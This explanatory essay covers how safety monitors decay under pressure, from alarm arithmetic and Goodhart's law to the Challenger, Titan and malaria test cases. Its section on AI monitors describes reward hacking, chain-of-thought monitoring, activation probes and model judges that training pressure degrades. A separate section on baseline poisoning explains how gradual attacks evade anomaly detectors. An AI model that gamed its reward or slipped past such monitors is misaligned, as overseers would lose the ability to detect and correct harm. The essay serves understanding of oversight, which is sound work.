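# How safety monitors lose their signal under sustained pressure

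## What a safety monitor measures and how its signal can decay

A safety monitor is a person, an instrument or a program that turns observations into a warning of harm. Smoke detectors, blood tests and bank examiners are monitors, and so is software that scans an AI system's output for signs of misuse. Monitors almost always measure a quantity that usually accompanies harm, rather than the harm itself, and people act on that quantity.

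The link between the measured quantity and the harm can weaken, sometimes for reasons related to the harm itself. A factory fined for its measured emissions has a motive to lower the meter's reading, even if its emissions don't fall. A strain of bacteria that the standard test misses keeps spreading while doctors treat the strains the test detects. The monitor can then be least reliable when the harm is greatest, and people who rely on it may mistake a flat or falling number of alarms for good news.

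### Signals, thresholds and error rates

A monitor's signal is the quantity it reads, such as a score, a count or a test result. Most monitors raise an alarm when the signal exceeds a threshold. The detection rate is the share of harmful cases that raise an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that raise one. (Epidemiologists call the detection rate sensitivity, and they call one minus the false-alarm rate specificity.) Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so a detection rate alone is weak evidence of how good a monitor is.

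The AUC is a common summary that doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one. AUC stands for "area under the curve", and the curve plots detection rate against false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means the signal is no better than chance. *ROC Analyses Based on Measuring Evidence Using the Relative Belief Ratio* cautions that a diagnostic test's usefulness in practice still depends on the cutoff and the errors that come with it.

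That caution is important when harm is rare and only a very low false-alarm rate is tolerable. Suppose that the scores of harmful and harmless cases follow bell curves of equal width. A monitor that catches 90% of harmful cases at a 1% false-alarm rate has an AUC of about 0.995. If its detection rate falls to 30% at the same false-alarm rate, its AUC is still about 0.90, which many readers would consider good.

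A monitor's signal decays when it gets worse at separating harmful cases from harmless ones. Moving the threshold trades missed harmful cases against false alarms but does not change how well the signal separates the two groups.

### The alarm equation

The number of alarms depends on four quantities. With N cases, a share p of them harmful, a detection rate d and a false-alarm rate f,

alarms = N[pd + (1 − p)f].

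The first term counts the harmful cases the monitor catches, and the second counts the false alarms. Suppose 0.1% of 100,000 cases are harmful, and the monitor has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. The share of harmful cases then doubles while the detection rate drops to 30%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful cases | 100 | 200 |
| Caught | 90 | 60 |
| Missed | 10 | 140 |
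| False alarms | 999 | 998 |
| Total alarms | 1,089 | 1,058 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 8.3% | 5.7% |

Harm has doubled and missed harm has grown fourteenfold, but the number of alarms has gone down. A count of this size varies by roughly 30 either way by chance, so an analyst who looked only at the total number of alarms would most likely report no change. If the detection rate had stayed at 90%, the total would have risen to 1,178, a large enough increase to notice.

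Rearranging the equation as N[f + p(d − f)] shows that alarms fall whenever p(d − f) falls. In this example, if harm doubles, the number of alarms stays the same when the detection rate drops to 45.5%, a loss of nearly half, and falls if the rate drops further. When harm is rare, the total also depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. Raising f from 1% to 1.1% adds about 100 alarms, more than all the true ones in the first column.

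The last row of the table shows the share of alarms that are real, pd / (pd + (1 − p)f). This is a standard epidemiology formula, and *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* presents it alongside the alarm equation. The share falls here too, but no one can know that until someone investigates the alarms.

### Fixed inaccuracy, drift and decay under pressure

A monitor can be inaccurate without decaying. If d and f are known and constant, the alarm equation can be solved for the harm share, p = (a − f)/(d − f), where a is the share of cases that raise an alarm. Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper.

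Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, work through a case from East Africa. Of 225 pregnant participants who took a rapid HIV test, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. A separate validation study put the test's detection rate at 94.1% and its false-alarm rate at 3.1%, and correcting for these rates lowers the estimated prevalence to 2.4%. The standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate itself. Most of it comes from the false-alarm rate, which the validation study estimated from only 32 uninfected people. Even a valid correction may therefore leave the estimate very uncertain. The correction fails completely when the detection rate equals the false-alarm rate, because a test that is equally likely to flag infected and uninfected people gives no information about how many are infected.

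The correction also works only if the error rates stay constant. *From case counts to probability sampling*, a simulation study of pandemic surveillance, states that the estimator is unbiased in large samples "under constant test characteristics". In the worked example above, an analyst who still assumed the old detection rate of 90% would correct the 1,058 alarms to about 65 harmful cases. That figure looks more careful than the raw count, but the true number is 200.

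Error rates also change through ordinary drift, such as when a sensor ages, a clinic starts to see older patients, or a chatbot's users take up new slang. Drift can raise the detection rate as easily as lower it, and it has no particular tendency to hide harm. Recalibrating the monitor on fresh cases corrects for drift until the next unrelated change.

Pressure is any selection, training or incentive that favours whatever the monitor does not flag. Under pressure, the monitor's errors become concentrated among harmful cases, because those are the cases that benefit from being missed, or simply the ones that survive when missed. Recalibration may then help only briefly, since the same pressure acts on the new threshold. Harm can skew the errors in a similar way without any selection or incentive, as when a flood carries away the gauge that measures the river.

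Drift is sometimes hard to distinguish from changes that the monitored system itself causes. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) discusses what machine-learning researchers call performativity, in which a deployed model changes the data later used to judge it. The standard example is a recommendation system whose suggestions alter its users' habits. Someone who saw only the data would call this drift, even though the recommendation system caused it. Alarm counts cannot show which is happening. A more direct check is to plant known positives, meaning harmful or simulated harmful cases, and see whether the monitor reacts.

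### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The best-known statement about measures under pressure began as a joke about monetary policy. Charles Goodhart was an economist at the Bank of England from 1968, and in his memoir, *Whither Now?* (1997), he recalls that the Bank asked him to study how well incomes and interest rates predicted people's demand for money. The results, published in 1970, suggested a fairly stable relationship, both for narrow money and for a broad measure that included interest-bearing deposits. The Bank used this finding as one argument for giving up direct controls on lending, and it introduced the new system in 1971. In 1972 and 1973, broad money grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain, so Goodhart's equation for it had failed within a couple of years of being estimated.

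The equation for narrow money held. Goodhart also noticed that similar equations were failing in most developed countries, and that the worst failure was nearly always in the aggregate the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. He put the observation in a footnote to *Problems of Monetary Management* (reprinted in 1984), a paper for a 1975 Reserve Bank of Australia conference that reviewed the troubles of the 1971 system. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes the original claim that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it for purposes of control. Goodhart's 1997 paraphrase drops the words "tend to". The familiar version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, comes from a paper the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern published the same year.

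It is debatable how far the British episode supports the law. Critics at the time blamed lax monetary policy. Goodhart puts much of the blame on the reform itself, which led banks to compete for deposits by offering higher interest rates. Narrow money stayed predictable, which somewhat supports his view. But the reform mostly affected interest-bearing deposits, which only the broad measure included, so comparing the two measures cannot separate the effect of relying on an indicator from the effect of changing the rules that govern what it measures.

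Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, stated his law in a 1976 paper on how the United States evaluated its social programmes. His law is that the more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more likely it becomes "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". In one of his examples, people trusted Chicago's census more than its vote count, even though the vote had elaborate safeguards and the census had very few. Campbell thought they were right, because jobs, money and power depended on the vote, while hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions. He described his evidence for the law as mostly anecdotal.

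In the second half of Campbell's law, the thing measured gets worse along with the measurement, which goes beyond anything in Goodhart's footnote. Campbell's example was a school experiment in Texarkana that paid private contractors according to gains in pupils' test scores. The contractors taught the answers to particular test items, so the scores stopped measuring learning and the pupils lost teaching time. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) uses Goodhart's and Campbell's names for a related distinction, between an agent that games a fixed evaluation and one that degrades the evaluation.

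Manheim and Garrabrant divide the failures now named after Goodhart into four variants. They describe a "regulator" who cares about a goal but cannot observe it, and so selects on a proxy.

- **Regressional:** choosing cases by an imperfect proxy also chooses for the proxy's error, so the cases with the best scores are predictably less good than they look.
- **Extremal:** selection pushes cases into a range where the old relationship no longer holds, as when the wind exceeds what an instrument was built for and the instrument reads low.
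- **Causal:** the regulator's own intervention breaks the link, as when a company builds so many windmills on the strength of a wind map that the windmills alter the wind.
- **Adversarial:** somebody with different goals, knowing or responding to the proxy, acts in a way that breaks its connection with the regulator's goal.

A safety monitor's goal is the absence of harm, and its proxy is a score below the threshold. The regressional variant is therefore always present, and Manheim and Garrabrant regard it as unavoidable with any inexact measure. The error it causes stays constant if the threshold and population are fixed. The monitor's signal decays when selection intensifies, for instance when a developer generates many candidates and keeps the one with the lowest score. This can happen without an opponent, which only the adversarial variant requires.

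### What can accumulate

"Sustained pressure" covers several things that build up in different ways, and a result about one may not apply to the others.

Harm can accumulate, which raises p in the alarm equation and may also damage the instrument or become part of what looks normal. Training steps can accumulate, each nudging a system towards whatever scores well. Attempts can accumulate too. If a monitor catches each attempt independently with a probability of 90%, the chance that at least one of ten gets through is about 65%. The detection rate is the same for every attempt, so exposure has grown but the monitor's signal has not decayed. The signal begins to decay when whoever makes the attempts keeps what worked and tries variations on it. The record can also accumulate, and a person or program reading ten thousand pages is more likely to miss a damning line, even though the line is no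 less damning.

### Monitors for AI systems

Much of the recent evidence on how a monitor's signal decays under training comes from language models, where researchers can control how much pressure they apply and compare a model before and after.

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent. Training satisfies its objective only approximately, because limits on the model's capacity, the data and the search each leave some error. Maier and colleagues therefore object to the usual description of the result as a system that maximises its reward. If a monitor's verdict is part of the reward, training puts pressure on that monitor.

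Reward hacking means earning reward, with or without intent, by exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) reviews the literature and attributes the problem to the proxy, the measure used in place of true quality. It reports that the gap between the two widens as optimisation continues, but also that Skalse and colleagues have proved conditions under which a proxy cannot be hacked. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes the problem in training runs that use a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people would prefer. Developers usually watch the reward and how far the model being trained has moved from its starting point. Citing experiments by Gao and colleagues, the paper reports that beyond a certain distance, human-preference quality falls while the reward continues to rise. Neither measurement reveals the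 decline, which shows up only in a separate evaluation outside the training loop.

A chain of thought is the reasoning that a language model writes before it answers or acts. A monitor can search this text for signs of a harmful plan before the model acts. The text is useful only to the extent that it relates to what the model then does. Monitorability is how well researchers can predict a model's behaviour from what a monitor can read.

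An activation probe is a small classifier that takes as input a model's activations, the long lists of numbers the model computes as it processes text. The probe is trained on labelled examples to turn those numbers into a score for something such as deception or a dangerous topic. It can therefore react even when the model writes nothing incriminating.

A model judge is a language model that scores another model's output, usually against written instructions. Developers use judges to screen behaviour after release and to supply rewards during training. A judge that supplies rewards is under direct pressure, because training favours any output the judge scores highly, even if it does so for the wrong reasons.

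### Where each route of decay acts

Each of these monitors, from the HIV test to the model judge, has four parts: the thing watched, the signal, the baseline (a description of normal behaviour to compare the signal against) and the reader who decides what the comparison means. In a hospital, these might be the patient, the level of a protein in the blood, the range found in healthy people and the doctor.

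Selection removes the harmful cases that the monitor can detect from the monitored population and leaves the rest, so the detection rate falls across the remaining population even though the instrument works exactly as before. Training and incentives weaken the connection between the signal and the harm while the harm continues. The harm itself can disable or saturate the instrument, which corrupts the signal, or build up slowly enough to enter the baseline, after which a bad reading looks normal. Long records and repeated false alarms can cause the reader to miss a warning even when the rest of the monitoring process has worked correctly.

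## Harm that changes the instrument or its baseline

A monitor's baseline often comes from data that already contain harm. A bank looking for fraudulent transfers, for instance, rarely has a set of transfers confirmed to be honest, so it may compare each transfer with the average of all transfers. The more fraud there is, the more it shifts that average.

### Masking

Statisticians speak of masking when outliers distort the mean and the spread so much that they no longer look like outliers. A short calculation gives the size of the effect. Suppose harmless readings have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A share e of all cases is harmful, and their readings have the same spread but centre on D. The mean of the pooled data is then eD, and the variance is 1 + e(1 − e)D², where the second term comes from the distance between the two groups. Measured against the pooled mean and spread,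 a typical harmful case scores

z = (1 − e)D / √(1 + e(1 − e)D²).

As D grows, the 1 under the root becomes negligible and z approaches √((1 − e)/e), because more extreme harm raises the spread almost as fast as it raises the reading. The score cannot exceed this ceiling, which depends only on how common the harm is.

The table shows results for D = 10, a difference that would be obvious on a chart of the two groups. The monitor uses the common three-sigma rule, which raises an alarm when a score exceeds 3. The last column shows the score from an alternative method that uses medians.

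| Harmful share | Typical score | Ceiling | Detection rate | Harmful cases caught per 100,000 cases | Score using medians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.0 | 9.9 | nearly 100% | 1,000 | 9.9 |
| 5% | 4.0 | 4.4 | 99% | 4,950 | 9.3 |
| 10% | 2.8 | 3.0 | 31% | 3,130 | 8.6 |
| 20% | 1.9 | 2.0 | nearly 0% | fewer than 1 | 7.0 |

Between the second row and the last, harm quadruples and the alarms stop. The baseline has failed, but the signal is still present in the raw readings, which separate the two groups almost perfectly. Sorting the cases by reading would put the harmful ones at the top. Because the data still show which cases are harmful, masking is easier to repair than most of the failures in later sections.

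Masking can matter even when harm is rare overall, because e is the share of bad readings in whatever batch the monitor uses for comparison. One bad reading in a batch of ten makes e 10%, so that reading can never score above 3, however extreme it is.

### Medians and their limit

The median is the middle reading when the readings are sorted, so making the largest readings even larger does not change it. The corresponding measure of spread is the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median of the readings' distances from their median. For bell-shaped data, multiplying the MAD by about 1.48 puts it on the same scale as the standard deviation.

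With 20% of cases harmful and D = 10, the median moves from 0 to 0.32 and the scaled MAD rises from 1 to 1.38. A typical harmful case then scores 7.0, which is what it would score using the ordinary mean and standard deviation if only 1% of cases were harmful. The score falls to 3.1 when 40% are harmful and to 2.2 at 45%, so for D = 10 the three-sigma rule fails somewhere between 40% and 45%. More extreme harm would raise these scores without limit, as long as harmful cases remain a minority.

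A median baseline resists harmful readings only while they make up less than half of the data. Beyond that point, the median is itself a harmful reading, and harmless cases begin to look abnormal. No method that relies only on what most of the data look like can do better, because it has no other way to tell which group is normal. The median is also less precise than the mean when the data are clean. For bell-shaped readings, it needs about 57% more data to reach the same precision.

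### Baselines that keep learning

To keep up with ordinary drift, many monitors update their baseline continuously. A common method is the exponentially weighted average. After each reading,

new baseline = (1 − λ) × old baseline + λ × reading,

where λ is a small weight such as 0.1. Older readings gradually lose influence.

Suppose the readings start to climb by v standard deviations at each step. Each update closes a fraction λ of the gap between reading and baseline, and the next reading widens it by v, so the gap settles at v/λ. If the alarm threshold is a gap of T, a climb slower than λT per reading never triggers it, apart from chance fluctuations, no matter how far the readings rise in total. With λ = 0.1 and T = 3, that limit is 0.3 standard deviations per reading.

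If the process climbs by 0.02 standard deviations per reading, then after 500 readings it has moved 10 standard deviations, as far as the harmful group in the masking example, while the average gap has stayed at about 0.2. Random noise would produce around 1.6 alarms over that period, compared with about 0.9 if nothing had changed, and this difference is too small to detect from the alarm log.

A smaller λ helps, at a cost. With λ = 0.01 the same climb eventually opens a gap of 2 standard deviations, and noise then pushes roughly one reading in six over the threshold. But after an honest jump of 5 standard deviations, such as a change of supplier might cause, the monitor would go on raising alarms for about 50 readings rather than 5. Choosing λ means deciding how quickly a change should come to count as normal, and the readings alone cannot settle that. (A cumulative sum, which adds up small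 departures from a fixed reference, can detect a slow climb without this particular trade-off.)

Some monitors update their baseline only with readings that raised no alarm. This keeps a sudden jump out of the baseline, but it only limits how fast a gradual change can move it. In the example, each reading just below the threshold can move the baseline by at most λT, or 0.3 standard deviations, so moving it by 10 standard deviations would take at least 34 readings.

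### Deliberate poisoning

Security researchers use "poisoning" to mean feeding a monitor data intended to distort what it learns. In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied poisoning in network intrusion detectors, which build a model of normal traffic from training data and flag departures from it. They evaluated several kinds of poisoning and developed a defence for a detector that uses principal component analysis. This detector finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in the training traffic and treats whatever doesn't fit them as suspicious. Its weakness resembles masking, because traffic that adds enough variation to the training data can become part of the normal pattern. If an operator regularly refits the model on recent traffic, anything one version lets through becomes training data for the next.

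How much damage poisoning can do depends heavily on what the attacker controls. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) analysed a detector that measures each new item's distance from the centre of earlier data and updates the centre as it goes. They worked out the best possible attack and derived bounds on what it could achieve. They studied two external constraints, a cap on the attacker's share of the traffic and a cap on the false-alarm rate. Poisoning works without constraints, but suitable ones put a strict upper limit on the attacker's gain. Tests on real web traffic and recorded exploits agreed closely with the theory.

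The weighted average shows how such caps can work. Suppose an attacker supplies a share s of the readings, each just under the threshold, and the rest are honest readings at the true mean of 0. Each attacker reading raises the baseline by λT, and each honest reading lowers it by λ times the distance it has moved. These effects balance when the baseline has moved by sT/(1 − s). With T = 3, an attacker who supplies 10% of the readings can shift the baseline by only a third of a standard deviation, and one who supplies 25% can shift it by one standard deviation.

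This limit holds only while the monitor accepts honest readings. If the baseline moves so far that honest readings raise alarms, and the monitor ignores every reading that raises one, nothing pulls the baseline back. But the false-alarm rate would then rise sharply, so an operator can keep the baseline from moving further by stopping updates whenever the rate passes a set level.

### ConfGuard

*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) considers factories where a program estimates from sensor data how many operating cycles a machine has left, and a language model uses the estimate to decide whether to order maintenance. Someone who tampers with the sensors could cause needless work on a healthy machine or suppress maintenance on a failing one. The paper puts the cost at $200 plus downtime for the first error and $50,000 for the second. In its experiment, an attacker controlled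 all the readings from a machine.

The ConfGuard monitor checks estimates of a machine's remaining life. Remaining life cannot rise, and it falls by at most one cycle per cycle of use. ConfGuard therefore takes the last k estimates it accepted, adjusts them for the cycles that have passed, and compares the new estimate with their median. If the difference is too large, it refers the decision to a human and leaves the new estimate out of the history.

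This moving baseline did much better than a fixed range of plausible values against an attacker with a single opportunity. On simulated data from 100 jet engines, an attacker who avoided detection could trigger needless maintenance in 52.9% of healthy periods under the fixed range and in 4.6% under ConfGuard with a history of 30 estimates. The attacker could suppress maintenance in 15.1% of periods near failure under the fixed range and in none under ConfGuard. ConfGuard referred only 2.7% of untampered periods to a human.

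An attacker who kept tampering, and kept each step within what ConfGuard would accept, did far better. The accepted estimates became the new baseline, and needless maintenance followed in 63.8% of healthy periods, compared with 100% under the fixed range. ConfGuard caught none of the attacked engines before the first harmful decision. The median gave no protection because the attacker supplied the whole history, not a minority of it. Shorter histories were easier to shift, and with five estimates the rate of needless maintenance rose to 86.8%. These figures are upper bounds because the simulated attacker knew every threshold and could place the estimate anywhere the tampering could reach.

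The main effect of the moving baseline was therefore false alarms about healthy machines, the less dangerous of the two errors. Persistent suppression succeeded in 22.1% of cases under ConfGuard, under the fixed range and with no monitor. Arunkumar and colleagues trace this to the program that estimates remaining life. Tampering could lower its estimate by 67 cycles in a typical period but raise it by only about 9, and this limit stopped the attack before any monitor made a difference. A program whose estimates were easier to raise might give a different result, so the experiment is poor evidence about how well ConfGuard would prevent the more dangerous error.

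Making ConfGuard more sensitive helped only a little, because a threshold limits each step and the persistent attacker can take many steps. With a history of five estimates, quadrupling the permitted referral rate cut this attacker's success from 86.8% to 77.5% but raised referral costs from $1.33 to $7.44 per decision.

Updating the baseline only at inspections helped more. An inspection every 25 cycles lowered the attacker's success rate from 63.8% to 48.0%, while 2.7% of untampered periods still went to a human. With an inspection every 50 cycles, the attacker's success rate was 65.5%, slightly worse than with continuous updating, because the old baseline no longer matched the machine and ConfGuard had to accept a wider range. Arunkumar and colleagues call this a partial repair and say that a full one needs a reference the attacker cannot write to.

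### O-ring erosion before Challenger

A baseline can also move without an attacker or an algorithm. The Space Shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the solid rocket boosters, past the two rubber O-rings meant to seal it.

Engineers first found erosion on an O-ring, which the design did not allow for, after the shuttle's second flight in 1981. But the shuttle had come back safely, and over later flights NASA and the booster's manufacturer came to treat erosion as an acceptable risk, within limits based on tests and earlier flights. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident, criticised one such limit. On an earlier flight, gas had eroded an O-ring to a depth of one-third of its radius. Officials described this as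 a safety factor of three, because in a test the ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep. Feynman objected that a ring that was never meant to erode has no safety factor of this kind, and that the erosion showed that something was wrong.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this process the normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). On her account, the people involved mostly followed the rules. Each anomaly went through a formal review, each review concluded that the risk was acceptable, and that conclusion became the starting point for the next review. The baseline kept moving, and its updates were biased because they could draw only on flights that had survived.

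As with masking, the readings still contained a warning. The night before the launch, engineers and managers discussed whether cold weather made the seals less reliable. The flights with O-ring damage, taken alone, showed no clear pattern by temperature. When the commission later added the flights without damage, it found that only three of the 20 flights with joint temperatures of 66°F (19°C) or above had shown damage, compared with all four at 63°F (17°C) or below. The temperature forecast for the launch was lower than the joint temperature on any of those flights.

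### The hull of the Titan

The submersible Titan imploded on 18 June 2023 while descending to the wreck of the Titanic, killing all five people aboard. Its operator, OceanGate, had built the main part of the hull from carbon fibre, an unusual material for a deep-diving vessel, and relied on sensors to warn of damage. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025) and the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169* both examine what those sensors recorded.

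Carbon fibres make a noise when they break. Eight acoustic sensors inside the Titan's hull detected these noises, and the system counted each one that was loud enough as a "hit". According to a former director of engineering whom the NTSB cites, 30 hits in a dive produced a yellow warning and 50 produced a red one, which meant the pilot should abort. Broken fibres do not mend, but the count went back to zero after every dive. If the hull had produced 25 hits on each of the Titan's 13 successful dives to the wreck, it would have accumulated 325 hits without triggering a warning.

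OceanGate based the thresholds on noises it had recorded from an earlier full-size hull, which had cracked, and from scale models that it tested to destruction or close to it. It expected the new hull to sound more and more like these as it deteriorated, giving the company time to retire it. But OceanGate had made the new hull by a different process, bonding five separately cured layers, and never tested a hull of this kind to failure, so it had no data on how one would sound before it failed.

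OceanGate had some grounds for confidence. In August 2020 it stopped a test of one scale model because the monitoring data showed that the model was about to fail. But the Transportation Safety Board of Canada describes a 2015 trial in which one end of a scale model gave way with no warning from the strain gauges, which measure how much a material deforms. OceanGate said the end had buckled. The NTSB also attributes the loss of the Titan to local buckling.

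On 15 July 2022, as the Titan came up from its 80th dive, people inside it and in a boat nearby heard a loud bang. Its sensors recorded a burst of noise, and readings from several strain gauges jumped. According to testimony reported by GeekWire, OceanGate decided the vessel had shifted in its frame, an explanation its director of engineering found reasonable at the time. The chief executive looked at the data and said, according to the NTSB, "Let's dive again and see what happens". The Titan made three more deep dives that month without triggering an alert, which could easily have seemed to confirm that nothing was wrong.

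OceanGate had plotted strain and depth separately against time, which made dives hard to compare because no two followed the same timetable. When the NTSB plotted strain against depth, a standard way to examine a material under load, it found a change after the 80th dive. Until then, strain had risen in a straight line with depth. On the next three dives, some gauges showed a curve near the surface and the usual straight line further down. The NTSB explains that separated layers of the hull respond differently at first but act together again once the water presses them firmly enough. It concludes that the layers had probably begun to separate and that OceanGate should have taken the Titan out of service at once.

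The Transportation Safety Board of Canada also found the change at shallow depths, where an average over the full descent could easily conceal it. The board compared a dive in August 2021 with one made four days after the bang in 2022. Over the full descent, strain increased with depth at nearly the same rate in both dives. But in the first 300 metres, one gauge's rate was 21% above its full-descent rate in 2021 and 98% above it in 2022.

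The NTSB attributes the first detectable damage to the bang. The Canadian board says nobody can determine whether the bang caused the later readings, because OceanGate did not inspect the hull thoroughly afterwards. It thinks the hull probably weakened with each dive. The 21% figure, from almost a year before the bang, gives some support to the gradual account, though it comes from a single gauge. On either account, OceanGate's data contained the evidence of damage eleven months before the implosion.

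Three of the eight acoustic sensors recorded nothing on any of the 2022 dives for which data survive. OceanGate could not tell during a dive whether a sensor was working, because a dead one just showed no data. Staff sometimes tested the sensors with a known positive, by striking the titanium rings at the ends of the hull and looking for the noise in the data. Seven of the 16 strain gauges were also faulty before the final dive, and most of the gauges could not be reached without taking the vessel apart.

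The system also ran only during dives. After the 2022 season the Titan spent months outdoors, where it was exposed to freezing temperatures, and in 2023 a ship towed it through about 2,900 nautical miles of open ocean. The NTSB believes the hull suffered further damage after the 82nd dive, possibly during this period, but no sensor was recording. None of the 2023 dives before the last went deeper than 10 metres, so OceanGate had no new readings under pressure to compare with the old ones. The implosion destroyed the system's records, which were stored on a computer inside the hull. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada concludes that the acoustic system did not function as intended on the final dive, but nobody can tell what its sensors picked up.

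## Selection that leaves only the harm a monitor cannot see

When people act on a monitor's alarms, the harm it cannot detect makes up a growing share of the remaining harm, even if nobody is trying to evade the monitor.

### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose a share q₀ of harmful cases is invisible to a monitor. In each round, people find and remove a share s of the visible cases and none of the invisible ones. After n rounds, the invisible share of the surviving harm is

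q = q₀ / (q₀ + (1 − q₀)(1 − s)ⁿ).

If 1% of harmful cases are invisible to the monitor at first and people remove half the visible ones each round, then after ten rounds 91% of the surviving harm is invisible. The monitor still catches half of the visible cases, but its overall detection rate falls from about 50% to 4%. This rate is s(1 − q), where s is the share of visible cases the monitor catches and q is the share of all cases that are invisible.

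Rarity protects less than one might expect. In this example, the invisible kind becomes the majority after seven rounds. If it had started a hundred times rarer, at 0.01%, this would have taken 14 rounds.

Whether the fall in the detection rate matters depends on whether the harm grows back. The table starts with 1,000 harmful cases, 10 of them invisible to the monitor, and shows the result after ten rounds if the survivors multiply between rounds. Visible and invisible cases multiply equally fast, so growth cancels out of the formula and the detection rate ends at 4% in every row.

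| Growth between rounds | Visible cases | Invisible cases | Total harm | Caught in the next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10 | 11 | fewer than 1 |
| 60% | 106 | 1,100 | 1,206 | 53 |
| 100% | 990 | 10,240 | 11,230 | 495 |

Without regrowth, the monitor succeeds. Almost 99% of the harm is gone, and the low detection rate describes only the remainder. With 60% growth, harm ends up a fifth higher than it began, while the number of cases caught per round drops from 495 to 53. Total harm does fall at first, to about 430 cases after six rounds, so anyone who compared the alarms with an independent count early on would have found that they agreed. With 100% growth, removal exactly offsets growth among the visible cases, so the monitor catches 495 cases every round while total harm grows elevenfold.

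The formula assumes that alarms lead to removal, since a monitor that only keeps records causes no selection. The invisible kind grows only if it also passes on its invisibility, as a parasite does to its offspring. Invisibility may also slow growth. If it does so by a share c per round, the invisible kind grows relative to the visible kind only while c is smaller than s, so removing visible harm more thoroughly speeds up the selection.

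### Malaria parasites without HRP2

Rapid malaria tests are a well-documented example. A rapid test for *Plasmodium falciparum*, the species that causes most malaria deaths, is a strip with antibodies that bind to a parasite protein in a drop of blood. The protein is usually histidine-rich protein 2 (HRP2), because tests for it tend to be more sensitive and withstand heat better than the alternatives. According to the review *Prevalence of Plasmodium falciparum lacking histidine-rich proteins 2 and 3*, 15 of the 16 malaria tests that the World Health Organization (WHO) had prequalified detected *P. falciparum* through HRP2. The review also reports that purchases of rapid malaria tests rose from 10 million in 2002 to 412 million in 2018. Since 2010, the WHO has recommended that clinics confirm malaria with a test or a microscope before treating it.

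Malaria tests that detect the protein HRP2 can miss parasites that have lost *pfhrp2*, the gene for it. Many tests also react to a related protein, HRP3, so a parasite is harder to detect if it has lost the gene for HRP3 as well. Patients with ordinary parasites get drugs that clear the infection, but a patient who carries only undetectable parasites tests negative, may go home untreated and can go on infecting mosquitoes.

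Eritrea introduced rapid malaria tests in 2006. In 2014 its malaria programme began to receive reports of negative results in patients whose parasites were visible under a microscope. The tests came from ten lots that had passed laboratory checks, which made a faulty batch less likely. Officials sent tests from the field to a laboratory, where they passed again on reference samples. Those samples evidently still contained HRP2, the protein the tests detect, so the check could show that the tests worked as designed but not that the parasites in patients had changed.

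*Major Threat to Malaria Control Programs by Plasmodium falciparum Lacking Histidine-Rich Protein 2* (Berhane, Anderson and colleagues, 2018) describes 50 patients examined at two Eritrean hospitals in March 2016. Microscopy and a test for a different protein confirmed each infection. Parasites without the *pfhrp2* gene infected 21 of 26 patients at one hospital and 10 of 24 at the other. The HRP2 test, which detects the protein made by that gene, missed all 31 of these infections and detected the other 19, or 38% of the total. The hospitals were in a region already known for false negatives, so these figures are not national estimates.

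Feleke, Reichert and colleagues (2021) later ran a much larger survey across the border, reported in *Plasmodium falciparum is evolving to escape malaria rapid diagnostic tests in Ethiopia*. In 2017 and 2018, they tested 12,572 people with malaria symptoms at 108 health facilities. Each person took two rapid tests, one of which also detected a second *P. falciparum* protein, lactate dehydrogenase (LDH). Of the 2,714 people who tested positive for *P. falciparum* on any measure, 361 were positive only for LDH. Genetic analysis of a sample of these 361 results showed that missing genes did not explain all of them. After allowing for this, the team estimated that HRP2 tests would miss 9.7% of *P. falciparum* cases because of *pfhrp2* deletion, with regional figures ranging from 1.1% in Gambella to 14.9% in Tigray.

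The WHO advises countries to change tests when gene deletions cause HRP2 tests to miss more than 5% of clinical cases. A national average can hide places well above that threshold, and survey results within Ethiopia vary widely. *Plasmodium falciparum pfhrp2 and pfhrp3 Gene Deletions from Persons with Symptomatic Malaria* found that about 1.4% of Ethiopian samples from 2016 to 2018 lacked only *pfhrp2* and 2.0% lacked both genes. By contrast, *Molecular, Transcriptomic, and Proteomic Characterization of Plasmodium Infections that Evade Detection* reports that a rapid test missed 26 of 29 infections in Mizan Aman, and that 27 of the 29 lacked both genes. That sample is very small, and some of the missed infections may have had too few parasites for the test to detect.

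### Did the tests cause the change?

A high share of undetectable parasites does not prove that testing favoured them. The Ethiopian survey covered one season, so it could not show the share rising. Its evidence for selection comes from the DNA next to the missing gene.

When a genetic variant spreads quickly, the DNA around it spreads too, because genetic mixing has had little time to separate them. Feleke and colleagues measured how often two parasites with the same variant also matched in the surrounding DNA. The probability of a match stayed at about 97% along the whole stretch they examined around the *pfhrp2* deletion, but dropped off quickly around the intact gene. All the *pfhrp2* deletions also had the same structure, which points to a single origin and a recent expansion. In Eritrea, Berhane and colleagues found much less genetic diversity among parasites without *pfhrp2* than among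 those with it.

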